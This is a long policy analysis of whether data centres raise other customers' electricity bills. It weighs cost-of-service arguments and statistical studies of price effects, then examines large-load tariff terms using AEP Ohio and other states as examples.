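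In *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap*, his 2026 blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Jacobs writes that no single state or federal agency has the authority to keep all data-centre costs out of other customers' bills. He thinks utilities and data-centre companies could do much more to prevent the problem themselves.

A data centre can connect directly to a power plant and claim that it owes nothing for the grid. Exelon, which owns utilities, estimated that one such arrangement would shift $58 million to $140 million in delivery charges to other customers. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, called this a "phantom" cost shift because the utility had never received the revenue it would supposedly lose. Constellation is right if the data centre doesn't use the grid. Exelon says the site would remain part of the grid and benefit from it, in which case other customers would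 be paying for a service the data centre uses.

Data centres could also raise market prices. If many nuclear plants sold their output directly to data centres, more expensive power would have to replace it in the market. Beer and colleagues consider this a matter for wholesale market rules rather than evidence of a retail subsidy. The distinction is fair, but households would pay the higher price either way.

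### What the review of contracts can prove

Martin and Peskoe give good evidence that commissions often approve special contracts without testing them thoroughly, but they do not show how many of those contracts were priced below cost, or by how much. The prices are mostly secret, and even if they were public, people could still disagree about the cost of serving one customer. The paper's subtitle, *How Utility Ratepayers Are Paying for Big Tech's Power*, is more definite than Peskoe's statement to Utility Dive that in many states the subsidy is "impossible to calculate".

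A clear example of a deliberate cost shift comes from Duke Energy's deal with a large customer that was not a data centre. Duke offered the customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a rival supplier, and internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The documents became public only because the rival sued. The case shows that a utility may have both the motive and the means to shift costs, and that an ordinary rate case might not reveal the shift. It doesn't show how common such shifts are.

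Martin and Peskoe also accept that a utility could overcharge a wealthy data centre and use the money to lower other customers' bills. They think this is unlikely, because a high price would drive the data centre elsewhere. A company that wants power quickly might still pay extra, so their argument is weaker where electricity is scarce.

Beer and colleagues reply that regulators can see confidential contracts and check whether the revenue covers the cost. This addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about superficial review. They also state that no quantitative study has found a past subsidy, but this is less reassuring where outsiders cannot see the prices needed to calculate one.

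### Incremental cost, average cost and the Amazon study

The main quantitative evidence on the other side comes from E3, which studied Amazon data centres in four utility territories and found that each site paid, on average, $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. Beer and colleagues, who also work for E3, present this as evidence that data centres can cover the costs they add and help pay for the existing grid.

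Much of the disagreement is about whether a data centre should cover its incremental cost or its average cost. Incremental cost is what the utility spends because the data centre arrived. Average cost, also called embedded cost, is the data centre's share of the cost of the whole system, including plants and lines built long ago.

Suppose a data centre buys 700,000 MWh a year at $80 per MWh, and a cost-of-service study estimates its share of average cost at $90 per MWh.

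| Compared with | If the utility has spare capacity (incremental cost $70) | If the utility has to build (incremental cost $110) |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | Surplus of $7 million | Shortfall of $21 million |
| Average cost | Shortfall of $7 million | Shortfall of $7 million |

If the utility has spare capacity, other customers are $7 million better off than if the data centre had gone elsewhere, but $7 million worse off than if it had paid a normal share. If the utility has to build more capacity, there would be a $14 million shortfall even if the data centre paid the full $90.

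Martin and Peskoe warn that a utility may use one measure when it seeks approval for a contract and the other when it sets everyone's rates. In the example, it could win approval by showing that $80 is more than $70, then use the $90 average in its next rate case to seek the missing $7 million from other customers.

Kentucky's commission tries to limit this risk. It allows discounts only when the utility has excess generating capacity, and for no more than five years or half the contract's term, whichever is shorter. The price must exceed the customer's marginal cost, and the customer must pay any fixed costs of serving it. The commission recently used these rules to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not trust the utility's forecasts of market and transmission prices.

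The Amazon surplus is small compared with a utility's total costs. For a utility that sells 20 TWh a year to other customers, $3.4 million would save a household using 1,000 kWh a month about 17 cents a month. An average over four territories can also include sites that lose the utility money. The result is evidence against the claim that data centres always need a subsidy, but weak evidence about a new site, particularly if the utility has run out of spare capacity.

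Much of the research favourable to data centres comes from one consultancy, E3. Virginia's legislature paid for E3's work on JLARC's study, while the Data Center Coalition, which represents Amazon, funded and reviewed the white paper by Beer and colleagues. The developer CloudHQ hired E3 to model Dominion's 2023 household rates with and without data-centre growth (E3, 2026). Because these reports come from the same firm, they don't independently confirm one another. That doesn't make their results wrong, and the JLARC projection was not good publicity for the industry.

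### Old sales figures and early costs

Even a good formula can give the wrong price if its figures are out of date. Costs and sales can change long before the next rate case, and analysts call the delay in updating rates regulatory lag.

Suppose a data centre adds 1 TWh of sales and $70 million of costs to the utility in the earlier example, which sells 10 TWh at $100 per MWh. If the price stays at $100, the utility collects $1,100 million against costs of $1,070 million and keeps the extra $30 million until the commission changes the rates or orders a refund.

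Customers can do worse if the utility updates only its costs. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining new cost estimates with older, lower sales figures to "lock in" higher rates. In the example, dividing $1,070 million by the old 10 TWh gives a price of $107 per MWh, while the correct 11 TWh gives about $97.30. If the utility charged $107 on 11 TWh, it would collect $107 million more than its costs. A commission can prevent this by requiring sales and cost figures from the same period.

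A utility can earn more than it planned when sales exceed its forecast. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, credited "better-than-budgeted sales" and favourable weather for the company's results in the third quarter of 2026. The results don't show how much data centres contributed. A utility can also pass such gains on to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Indiana power provider proposes $59 million rate cut for state* reports that the company attributed its proposed cut to growing revenue from data centres and other large customers.

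Delay can also hurt households when a utility's costs rise before the data centre's demand does. If a utility finishes a $400 million line two years before a data centre reaches full power, customers may owe about $48 million a year for it, at the 12% annual charge used in earlier examples. The data centre will pay only a small part of that if the formula counts its actual demand. If the utility cannot change its rates until the next rate case, its shareholders bear the cost until then.

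The type of charge affects who gains from delays in updating rates. Virginia adjusts Dominion's transmission rider every year but reviews its base rates every two years. New transmission costs can therefore reach bills quickly, while the company may keep extra revenue from base rates for longer. JLARC recommends more frequent updates, as do Beer and colleagues. These would pass on savings sooner. Where a data centre needs expensive new equipment, they would also raise other customers' bills sooner, unless the utility commission charges that cost to the data centre.

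## What statistical studies of past electricity prices show

Cost-of-service studies test whether data centres pay their share of a utility's costs. Statistical studies test whether prices rose more where data centres, or electricity use in general, grew faster. They use the prices customers paid, but they have to separate the effect of data centres from everything else that changed at the same time.

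### Prices in fast-growing states

In most states where electricity sales grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, inflation-adjusted average prices fell. LBNL and the consultancy Brattle found this in their comparison of states, which they extended to 2025 and updated again in July 2026. North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska are among the clearest cases. North Dakota's average price fell 7% even before adjusting for inflation, according to Rhodium Group.

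The pattern is weaker for households. Before adjusting for inflation, their rates rose even in North Dakota, though by less than the national average in all three states. *Retail rate trends in the US* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026), a report by the consultancy Charles River Associates, gives these increases for the five years to October 2025: 1.3 cents per kWh in North Dakota, 1.4 in Nebraska and 2.1 in New Mexico, compared with 4.0 nationally.

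PJM is the exception; according to Beer and colleagues, LBNL did not find the same relationship there. Charles River's figures show household increases of 4.5 cents in Ohio, 5.2 in Pennsylvania, and 6.2 in both Maryland and New Jersey. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the relationship between growth and prices as "mixed and uncertain", which is more cautious than most press accounts of the work.

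The comparison also covers growth in electricity use by all customers, including factories and oil fields, so it is only indirect evidence about data centres.

### Other reasons prices rose

The largest increases were in places with few new data centres. After inflation, average prices rose by more than 6 cents per kWh in California and more than 4 cents in Maine between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive's account of the LBNL data.

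In California, wildfires were the main cause of the increase in prices. DeCourcey and Saraswat found in the accounts that utilities file with FERC that much of the increase in costs came from spending on wildfires and their prevention. Data centres can explain very little of the increase. Using the Dallas Fed's model of power plants, described earlier, Kay and colleagues found that data centres added less than $0.75 per MWh (less than a tenth of a cent per kWh) to wholesale prices in most of California, even if every site ran at full power.

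New York and New England depend heavily on gas, and most of their utilities buy power rather than own plants, so higher gas prices reached customers quickly. Rhodium Group also lists storm repairs and the cost of meeting state renewable energy requirements as causes of higher prices. In Maine, payments to customers who subscribe to community solar projects added to bills in 2025. By contrast, federal tax credits for existing nuclear reactors reduced generation costs in North Carolina.

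Spending on local wires rose almost everywhere. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues say this increase began in the mid-2010s and expect it to continue as utilities replace ageing equipment, prepare for extreme weather and serve new demand. Data centres add to the new demand, but a utility would have to replace a 50-year-old transformer on a residential street even if there were no data centres.

DeCourcey and Saraswat conclude that data centres "did not trigger increases in retail rates, with one exception", PJM's capacity market. The conclusion is sound for California and the Northeast, but those are the only regions whose utility accounts they analysed in detail. For the rest of the country, they rely on timing and location, arguing that few very large data centres had opened and that most were being built where rates had risen little. That is reasonable evidence about most data centres' effects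 so far, but it can't rule out effects in a capacity market, where customers pay for forecast demand before a data centre opens.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Lower prices in fast-growing states fit the idea that new customers help pay a utility's fixed costs, but they also fit at least three other explanations.

Companies that use a lot of electricity prefer places where it is cheap. If data centres and factories choose states where they expect prices to stay low, those states will have both fast growth in electricity use and low prices, even if the growth does nothing to lower prices.

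High prices also reduce sales. Watten and colleagues cite research suggesting that a 10% price increase cuts use by about 1% in the short run, and customers can cut use further over several years by insulating their homes, installing solar panels or moving a factory. Sales will therefore tend to grow slowly in states where prices are rising rapidly.

Falling sales raise prices too. If a utility with mostly fixed costs loses 10% of its sales to rooftop solar, it has to charge the remaining customers up to 11% more per kWh. LBNL found that falling sales magnified price increases in California, New York and New England. This is the average-cost effect in reverse, but it is weak evidence about how a new data centre would affect prices, because a utility may have to build a power plant to serve the data centre and never has to build one because it lost sales.

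### The EPRI study

Watten and colleagues tried to get around these problems in their study for EPRI, published in June 2026. They wanted to isolate differences in data-centre growth that were unrelated to electricity prices, so they used an instrument, a factor that affects where data centres go but should not otherwise affect prices. Their instrument is the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state.

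The reasoning is that telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cables along the highways, and data centres need good fibre connections. Planners in 1947 could not have known about 21st-century electricity prices. The study covers 48 states from 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 GW of data-centre capacity, excluding cryptocurrency mines. The calculation has two stages:

1. Predict each state's data-centre capacity from its planned highway mileage, along with its population, economic output, household electricity sales, region and the year.
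2. Compare household prices with that predicted capacity, controlling for the same factors.

| Comparison | Coefficient | 95% range | Strength of instrument (F) | Effect of doubling capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within each state, no instrument | −0.003 | Not reported | None used | −0.2% |
| Highway plan, 2015–2024 | −0.035 | −0.121 to −0.014 | 7.9 | −2.4% |
| Highway plan, 2019–2024 | −0.017 | −0.034 to −0.006 | 21.6 | −1.2% |
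| Highway plan, year-to-year changes | 0.000 | −0.002 to 0.002 | 96.9 | None |

The F statistic measures how well planned mileage predicts data-centre capacity. Economists call an instrument weak when this statistic is below about 10, because ordinary margins of error become unreliable. The main estimate falls below that level, so Watten and colleagues calculated the ranges in the table with the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains valid with a weak instrument. Both ranges for price levels are entirely below zero, so a weak instrument alone cannot explain the result. The estimates could still be biased if planned mileage is related to prices for some reason other than data-centre capacity.

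### Whether the numbers support the headline

Watten and colleagues overstate the effect their coefficients imply when they write that doubling data-centre capacity lowers household prices by 3.5%. The coefficients are elasticities, and the study measures capacity on a scale that behaves like a natural logarithm, so doubling capacity adds 0.69. Multiplying that by the coefficient of −0.035 gives a fall of 2.4%. Capacity would have to grow about 2.7 times for prices to fall by 3.5%.

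The more widely reported figure is that data centres lowered household rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. Watten and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the coefficient for the full study period (−0.035) by an average capacity increase of 1.6, which they describe as 160% growth. On a logarithmic scale, an increase of 1.6 means capacity grew almost fivefold. Their coefficient for 2019 to 2024 would give a fall of 2.7% if capacity grew fivefold, or 1.6% if it grew by 160%, both less than half the reported figure.

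A fall of 6% is also hard to reconcile with how much electricity data centres use. According to the study's appendix, 10% more demand should lower average prices by about 5% where the grid has spare capacity. Data centres' share of national electricity use rose by about 2.6 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, which at that rate would lower prices by little more than 1%.

The logarithmic scale causes a further problem in states that started with no data centres. The study measures capacity in kilowatts added since the start of the period. Taken literally, the main coefficient implies that a state's first 100 MW would cut household prices by about 35%. That is implausible, and the study would be more convincing if it showed that the result did not depend on these states.

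### Whether the highway plan is a good instrument

Planned highway mileage may affect electricity prices through factors other than data centres. Large, thinly populated states tend to have long highways. They may also have long power lines, cheap land for wind farms, or nearby coal mines, all of which affect the cost of electricity. Highways also attract factories and warehouses, which add to electricity demand. The study controls for population and economic output but not for land area, fuel resources or industry.

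Studies usually control for such differences with a state fixed effect, which removes anything about a state that stays the same over the period and leaves only changes. Watten and colleagues could not use one with their instrument, because the 1947 plan never changes and a fixed effect would remove it too. They grouped the states into 16 regions instead, so their estimate mainly reflects differences in price levels between neighbouring states.

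Texas, California, New York and Florida each form their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to the comparison. The result therefore provides little evidence about Texas, which has the country's second-largest concentration of data centres. Virginia, which has the largest, is compared only with North and South Carolina, so the evidence on it depends on how it differs from those two states.

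The study doesn't report whether states with more planned highway already had lower prices in, say, 2005. If they did, data centres built after 2015 cannot have caused the difference.

The result for year-to-year changes adds to this concern. It has by far the strongest instrument and the narrowest range, and it shows no effect. Watten and colleagues suggest that data centres take time to lower prices, which is plausible because rate cases are slow. But one would also expect no effect if the states with more data centres had simply been cheaper all along.

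A separate analysis of utilities' costs in the study shows how misleading correlations can be. When a utility's sales to businesses were 10% higher, its total costs were about 5% lower. Watten and colleagues acknowledge that extra demand is unlikely to reduce a utility's total costs, and suggest that businesses may instead use less power or leave when prices rise.

The EPRI study is reasonable evidence against the claim that data centres caused large increases in household rates across the country before 2025. It is much weaker evidence that data centres lowered rates, and the size of any reduction is very uncertain.

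### What happens to prices near a new data centre

Yue and Zeng, of Georgia Tech, found that average electricity prices rose by about 5% in counties where a data centre opened between 2010 and 2024, relative to counties that did not yet have one. They compared prices three years before and three years after each data centre started operating. The increase was 6.6% for industrial customers and 3.6% for both households and commercial customers.

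These figures apply only to counties that share a utility with few others. A utility usually charges the same rates across its whole territory, so if it serves 20 counties and a data centre raises its costs by 2%, prices rise by 2% in all 20. Comparing the host county with its neighbours would then show no effect. Yue and Zeng found weaker or statistically insignificant results where many counties share a utility, and they attribute this to the difficulty of measuring the effect.

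That is a fair explanation, but it limits how widely the 3.6% applies. Counties with a utility almost to themselves are probably often served by a small cooperative or city-owned system, and a single data centre can affect a system like that more than it would affect a company with millions of customers. The industrial figure is also hard to interpret, because the data centre may be an industrial customer and pay a different price from existing factories.

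In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), economists at Chicago and Yale, argue that before-and-after comparisons are unreliable because companies choose where to build. They used two instruments to study electricity price changes from 1995 to 2020. One combines a county's distance from a long-distance fibre connection with data-centre growth in China. The other combines the county's share of the country's urban, college-educated population in 1980 with data-centre growth in all other countries outside the United States. Growth abroad is a proxy for worldwide demand for computing, which no single American county controls.

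The study found that data centres raised electricity prices, with a coefficient of 0.009 by 2020. It reports this as roughly 0.9% for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale, but the effect is probably 0.9 *cents* per kWh, because its transformation of the data resembles a logarithm only for large numbers and hardly changes a price such as $0.10. The study also reports that the average county's price rose by 0.038 over the 25 years. As a percentage, that would be 3.8%, but average US prices rose by more than half, from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents per kWh. That increase of 3.7 cents, or $0.037, almost exactly matches the study's figure.

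On that reading, doubling a county's data-centre revenue would add about 0.6 cents per kWh, or 6% of the 2020 price. This seems too large, probably because both instruments favour cities in states such as California and Massachusetts, where prices rose for other reasons. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the coefficient fell to 0.001 and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error still allows an increase of about 0.3 cents for each doubling, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that households would notice. In a later version of the abstract, Alvarez and colleagues write that the price effects "emerge later".

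The EPRI and Chicago–Yale studies reach opposite conclusions using similar methods. Both use old geographic patterns to predict where data centres were built, and both get a clear result only when they compare places that differ in many other ways. Within states, EPRI's estimate without an instrument is just below zero and the Chicago–Yale estimate is just above it.

### From wholesale prices to utility rates

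Ryu and Hiatt (2026), of the USC Marshall School of Business, looked for effects at three levels. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, summarises the results:

- At individual points on California's grid, the arrival of a data centre raised congestion costs by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh.
- Across 55 pricing zones in PJM, Texas and two central US markets, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data centre arrived.
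- At the retail level, doubling a utility's data-centre capacity went with a 0.62% increase in household prices, or about $1 per MWh.

The first two results come from comparing periods before and after data centres opened. The zone result needs some caution because it comes entirely from the part of the price that covers generating power. In markets such as PJM, that part is the same in every zone at any given moment. The estimate must therefore come from comparing different markets or dates, and fuel costs, weather and power plant closures could also have differed between them. Ryu and Hiatt adjusted for gas prices but may not have adjusted for all of these factors.

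For a typical household, the retail increase from one doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity is less than $1 a month. If capacity grew eightfold, which is three doublings, the increase would be nearly 2%, or up to $3 a month. The effect appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which is broadly consistent with Yue and Zeng's results. It was not statistically significant for investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. NCEA accepts that the retail result is an association and could be too high if fast-growing areas attract data centres and also have rising costs for other reasons.

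Kay and colleagues avoid some of these problems by simulating power plants, so they don't need to find similar regions without data centres. They estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6%, but this depends on how well the model represents the real grid. Simulated and actual output at individual units correlated at 0.63 by the hour and 0.86 by the year, so the model is better at annual averages than at particular hours. It also covers only the running costs of power plants, not the cost of new plants and wires, which affects retail bills. Separately, Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, forecast that data centres will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual US consumer inflation in 2030.

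### The studies compared, and who paid for them

| Study | What it compares | Years | Result | Institution or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL and Brattle | Growth in all electricity use and prices, by state | 2019–2025 | Faster growth mostly went with lower real prices, except in PJM | Federal research centre, with a consultancy |
| Watten and colleagues | States, using the highway plan | 2015–2024 | Household prices 1.2 to 2.4% lower per doubling, or no effect | EPRI, owned by utilities |
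| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after a data centre opens | 2010–2024 | Household prices 3.6% higher where few counties share a utility | Georgia Tech |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, using fibre and education | 1995–2020 | Higher prices, but close to zero within states | Chicago and Yale |
| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities with more and fewer data centres | 2015–2025 | Household prices 0.62% higher per doubling | USC Marshall, a partner of NCEA |
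| Kay and colleagues | Simulated grid with and without data centres | 2021 to September 2025 | Wholesale prices 2 to 6% higher | Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas |
| DeCourcey and Saraswat | Causes of utilities' rising costs | Five years to October 2025 | Other causes, except in PJM | Edison Electric Institute |

The Edison Electric Institute represents investor-owned utilities, and Latitude Media describes EPRI as utility-owned. Utilities profit from building equipment for data centres, so they benefit from research showing that other customers do not pay for it. Google supported the Columbia University report by Millican and colleagues, which also found that real prices had fallen where demand had grown fastest.

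University and central bank researchers have found price increases more often than the industry's researchers have, but funding doesn't fully explain the difference. LBNL, a federal research centre, found much the same correlation between growth and prices as the industry's researchers did. Researchers disagree about cause mostly because their studies compare different things.

A sponsor's influence may be easier to see in how it presents the results. NCEA, which blames wind and solar policy for rising rates, subtitled its brief *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, although Ryu and Hiatt found increases at all three levels they examined. The retail increase was small enough to support a milder version of that claim.

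### Why PJM customers can pay more when the studies find lower prices

PJM's ninefold increase in capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The EPRI study ends in December 2024, before that increase, and LBNL's data include seven months of it. Latitude Media adds that until 2024 the grid still had excess capacity and generation costs were falling, conditions under which a new customer is most likely to lower prices.

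Fixed-price contracts and the gaps between rate cases also delay the effect on bills, so a study of 2024 prices partly measures costs from before the AI boom. Regulators approved 64% of the money that electric utilities requested in rate increases between 2021 and 2025, according to Utility Dive, and LBNL expects these requests to push prices up further.

A national average can hide opposite effects in different states. For example, if data centres lowered prices by 3% in 35 states and raised them by 5% in 13, the average effect across the 48 states would be a fall of 0.8%. That average would be correct, but it would not show how bills changed in the 13 states.

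Comparisons between states also miss any nationwide effect of data centres, for example on the price of gas or transformers.

PJM's capacity auction spreads the cost of Virginia's data centres across the region. Household rates rose by 3.1 cents per kWh in Virginia over the five years to October 2025 and by 6.2 cents in New Jersey, according to DeCourcey and Saraswat. Part of New Jersey's increase comes from data centres in other states, because its customers are far more exposed to auction prices than those of Virginia's main utility. Comparing the two states without accounting for this would wrongly suggest that data centres keep prices down.

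Watten and colleagues tested for spillovers by adding up the data centres in the states bordering each state. The instrument in that test was so weak (an F statistic of 0.7) that the 95% range had no upper or lower limit. The test would also have missed the link between Virginia and New Jersey, which don't share a border. A better test would treat PJM as a single market and compare it with other regions, using prices from after June 2025. Even that comparison would have a wide margin of error, because the country has so few regional markets.

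## Tariffs that make large new customers carry their own costs

Many state commissions approved large-load tariffs before researchers could settle how data centres affected past prices. These tariffs are published rate schedules that commit a very large customer to pay for what the utility builds for it. They can keep the cost of an unused substation off household bills, but they do much less to limit regional capacity and energy prices, which data centres can raise for everyone.

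### What each clause is for

A utility that builds for a data centre takes the risk that the developer has asked for more power than it needs, or will open late, close early or go bankrupt. Most tariffs deal with these risks in separate clauses.

| Clause | What the customer accepts | Main risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Special terms if its demand exceeds a set number of MW | Very large projects on rates designed for smaller ones |
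| Upfront payment | Paying for its connection before or during construction | Equipment built for a site that never opens |
| Contract length | Paying for service for a fixed number of years | Early departure |
| Ramp schedule | Reaching its contracted demand by set dates | Capacity that sits reserved but unused |
| Minimum bill | Paying for a set share of its contracted demand | A site that uses less than it asked for |
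| Collateral | Providing cash or a financial guarantee | Bankruptcy and missed payments |
| Exit fee | Paying a lump sum to leave before the contract ends | Costs that remain after it leaves |

Frick and Lam (2025), in *Large Loads*, also list rules on flexible demand and backup generators, which mainly affect how a site runs.

The clauses depend on one another. An exit fee is worth little if the company is insolvent and the utility holds no collateral, and a minimum bill applies only while the contract runs. Even a low size threshold can fail if a developer can split one campus into several smaller customers.

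Upfront payment protects other customers most, because the developer has already paid for the equipment if the project fails. But a utility normally earns no return on equipment that a customer paid for, so its shareholders have a reason to prefer that the utility finance the equipment and recover the cost through a long contract.

### A 300 MW contract, worked through

Suppose a data centre contracts for 300 MW at $10 per kW per month and must pay for at least 85% of that capacity. At full use it pays $3 million a month. If it uses only 150 MW, it still pays for 255 MW, or $2.55 million, instead of the $1.5 million it would owe without the minimum.

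The minimum also discourages exaggerated requests. A developer that needs 200 MW but contracts for 300 MW pays an extra $550,000 a month, or $6.6 million a year. However, the customer saves nothing on this charge by cutting its demand below 255 MW, even when the grid is short of power.

The minimum of $2.55 million a month brings in $30.6 million a year. If the utility's equipment cost $200 million to build, it costs $24 million a year at the 12% annual charge used in earlier examples, which leaves $6.6 million towards the shared grid. A 60% minimum would bring in only $21.6 million, less than the annual cost of the equipment. If the equipment cost $300 million, even the 85% minimum would fall $5.4 million a year short.

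A ramp schedule lowers the early payments. If the contracted demand rises in four yearly steps of 75 MW, the minimum bills over those years total $76.5 million, while the utility's costs for the $200 million of equipment total $96 million. The utility can avoid most of that gap by building in stages, but a substation or a line is hard to build a quarter at a time.

If the data centre leaves after five years, $175 million of the original $200 million is still unrecovered, because the equipment loses $5 million of book value each year over a 40-year life. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum bills would be $91.8 million. If the commission requires the utility to credit the whole fee against the equipment, $83.2 million remains unrecovered.

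Other customers would then pay about $8 million in the first year for return and depreciation, before taxes and upkeep. If they buy 10 TWh a year, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $10 a year, or about $21 without the exit fee. If another customer takes over the capacity, the cost to households could be close to zero.

A data centre that leaves after completing a 12-year contract owes no exit fee, even though $140 million, or 70% of the cost, is still on the utility's books. Households then pay that remainder. Commissions could require faster depreciation or a larger upfront payment, but both make the early years more expensive for the data centre.

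In E3's modelling of Virginia's new rate class, Bertolacini and colleagues estimate that revenue from a 100 MW data centre would pay back the investment made for it in about 13 years, compared with about 16 years for the same capacity serving homes. Thirteen years is quick for a power system, but it is longer than many of the contracts last.

They also found that the collateral from a company with a good credit rating would cover most of the revenue the utility expects from it in the first year, and that collateral from a company with weaker credit could exceed that revenue. The collateral protects the utility against late payments but would cover only a small part of the cost if the company left early.

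### How far the tariffs have spread

For a September 2026 survey of large-load tariffs and similar agreements, LBNL and Brattle tracked 264 filings and compared 55 of them on 18 design elements, according to Martucci (2026), *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*.

The median minimum contract term is 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five among earlier ones, according to the American Public Power Association. Some of the newer tariffs are still proposals, so commissions could approve shorter terms. Size thresholds in the sample range from 0.3 MW to 150 MW, and the average has risen sharply since early 2025. A higher threshold exempts ordinary factories but leaves mid-sized data centres on standard rates.

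Minimum bills, collateral and direct charges for connection works are now established practice. More recent tariffs add ramp schedules, exit fees and studies of a project's effect on the grid before service begins. Some let the utility reassign a departing customer's capacity. Others include a "hold-harmless" test, which requires the utility to show that existing customers are not subsidising the new one. How much the test protects existing customers depends on whether the utility compares the new customer's payments with average or incremental cost.

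Counts of these tariffs vary with the definition. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counts 29 large-load tariffs that state regulators approved in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined. It also lists approved or proposed tariffs or service rules in 36 states. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, counts 53 tariffs for 2025 from the same database because it includes proposals. Bertolacini and colleagues cite a narrower count of tariffs specifically for data centres, which found them at 25 utilities in 19 states.

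### Ohio, where 30 gigawatts of requests became 5.6

The best-documented case is AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. In 2023 it stopped accepting new data centres because requests exceeded what its grid could supply. About 50 customers eventually asked for 30 GW in total, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Its existing customers' combined demand peaked at between 8 and 10.5 GW.

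AEP Ohio applied for a special tariff in May 2024, and two rival settlements followed that October. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group signed the first. AEP Ohio signed the second with the staff of the state utilities commission, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households. In July 2025 the commission adopted the second settlement and ordered AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium (PUCO, 2025).

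AEP Ohio's tariff applies to data centres above 25 MW, which must pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* lists a 12-year contract, a four-year ramp, an exit fee of three years' payments, and collateral worth half the minimum charges unless the customer has strong credit. Technology companies had proposed a 50 MW threshold, lower minimum bills and easier exit terms, according to News From The States.

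| Stage | Data-centre demand |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers that paid for a formal study | 13,023 MW |
| Developers that signed contracts under the tariff | 5,642 MW |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12,219 MW |

AEP Ohio told the commission in February 2026 that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as it was designed to do. About 70% of the fall came when developers had to request and pay for a study, and the rest came when they saw the contracts. The withdrawals at the study stage are good evidence that many requests were not firm, since a serious developer would be unlikely to abandon a multi-billion-dollar campus over a study fee. They are weaker evidence for the effect of the contract terms, because a simple application fee might have removed many of the same projects.

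The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes even the starting figure of 30,000 MW. Its president said that AEP gave this figure to the media but never used it in planning, and that the company had not changed what it was telling PJM about future demand, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). AEP Ohio says it will use the smaller total for PJM's transmission planning.

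The association's suspicion of the forecasts gained some support in March 2026, when the commission's staff reviewed those behind AEP Ohio's transmission charge. They found that the utility had overstated growth and counted some data-centre demand more than once. AEP accepted corrected numbers, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026). A tariff that removes weak projects helps other customers only if the utility also takes those projects out of its forecasts.

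The older contracts, which make up 68% of the roughly 17,900 MW that AEP Ohio now has under contract, are a larger gap. The law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* explains that the tariff covers customers signing up for new or expanded service. Unless the older customers expand, most of the data-centre demand heading for central Ohio will presumably be on weaker terms.

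The Data Center Coalition said it was "very disappointed" with the decision (WYSU, 2025). The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility should not be able to single out one industry. *Battle at the Supreme Court* (Scioto Post, 2026) reports that the Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff in March 2026. The manufacturers have a point, since a steel mill that closed early would leave the same kind of cost behind. Applying the tariff to customers above a certain size in every industry would meet their objection, though the doubtful requests in Ohio's queue came from data centres.

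The association also says the minimum bills are a source of profit. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), it quotes the company crediting contractual minimums, along with higher peak demand, for its growing revenue. The minimums exist to bring in money when a site uses little power, so higher revenue does not show that the tariff is flawed. Households benefit only once the commission counts that revenue when setting their rates.

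### Terms in other states

Indiana reached similar terms with much less conflict. In February 2025 its commission approved a settlement for Indiana Michigan Power, which belongs to the same parent company as AEP Ohio. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and consumer advocates signed it. The rules apply to large customers in any industry. They count a company's sites together, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by splitting a project.

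| State | Who is covered | Contract | Minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, AEP Ohio | Data centres above 25 MW | 12 years, with a four-year ramp | 85% |
| Indiana, Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across a company's sites | 12 years after a ramp of up to five | 80% |
| Michigan, Consumers Energy | Data centres of 100 MW or more | 15 years | 80% |
| Georgia, Georgia Power | New customers above 100 MW | Set in each contract | Set in each contract |
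| Oregon, investor-owned utilities | Data centres above 20 MW | At least 10 years | Set by the commission |

Similar minimum-bill percentages can apply to different parts of the bill. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own power plants, so its minimum bill mainly covers its spending on wires. Utilities in Indiana, Michigan and Georgia also own plants, and their minimum bills can help pay for generation. An 80% minimum that includes generation may therefore protect households more than an 85% minimum for wires alone.

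Michigan's commission set its terms in November 2025. Its 15-year contracts come closer to the life of the equipment, but a line with a 40-year life would still have more than 60% of its cost outstanding when the contract ended.

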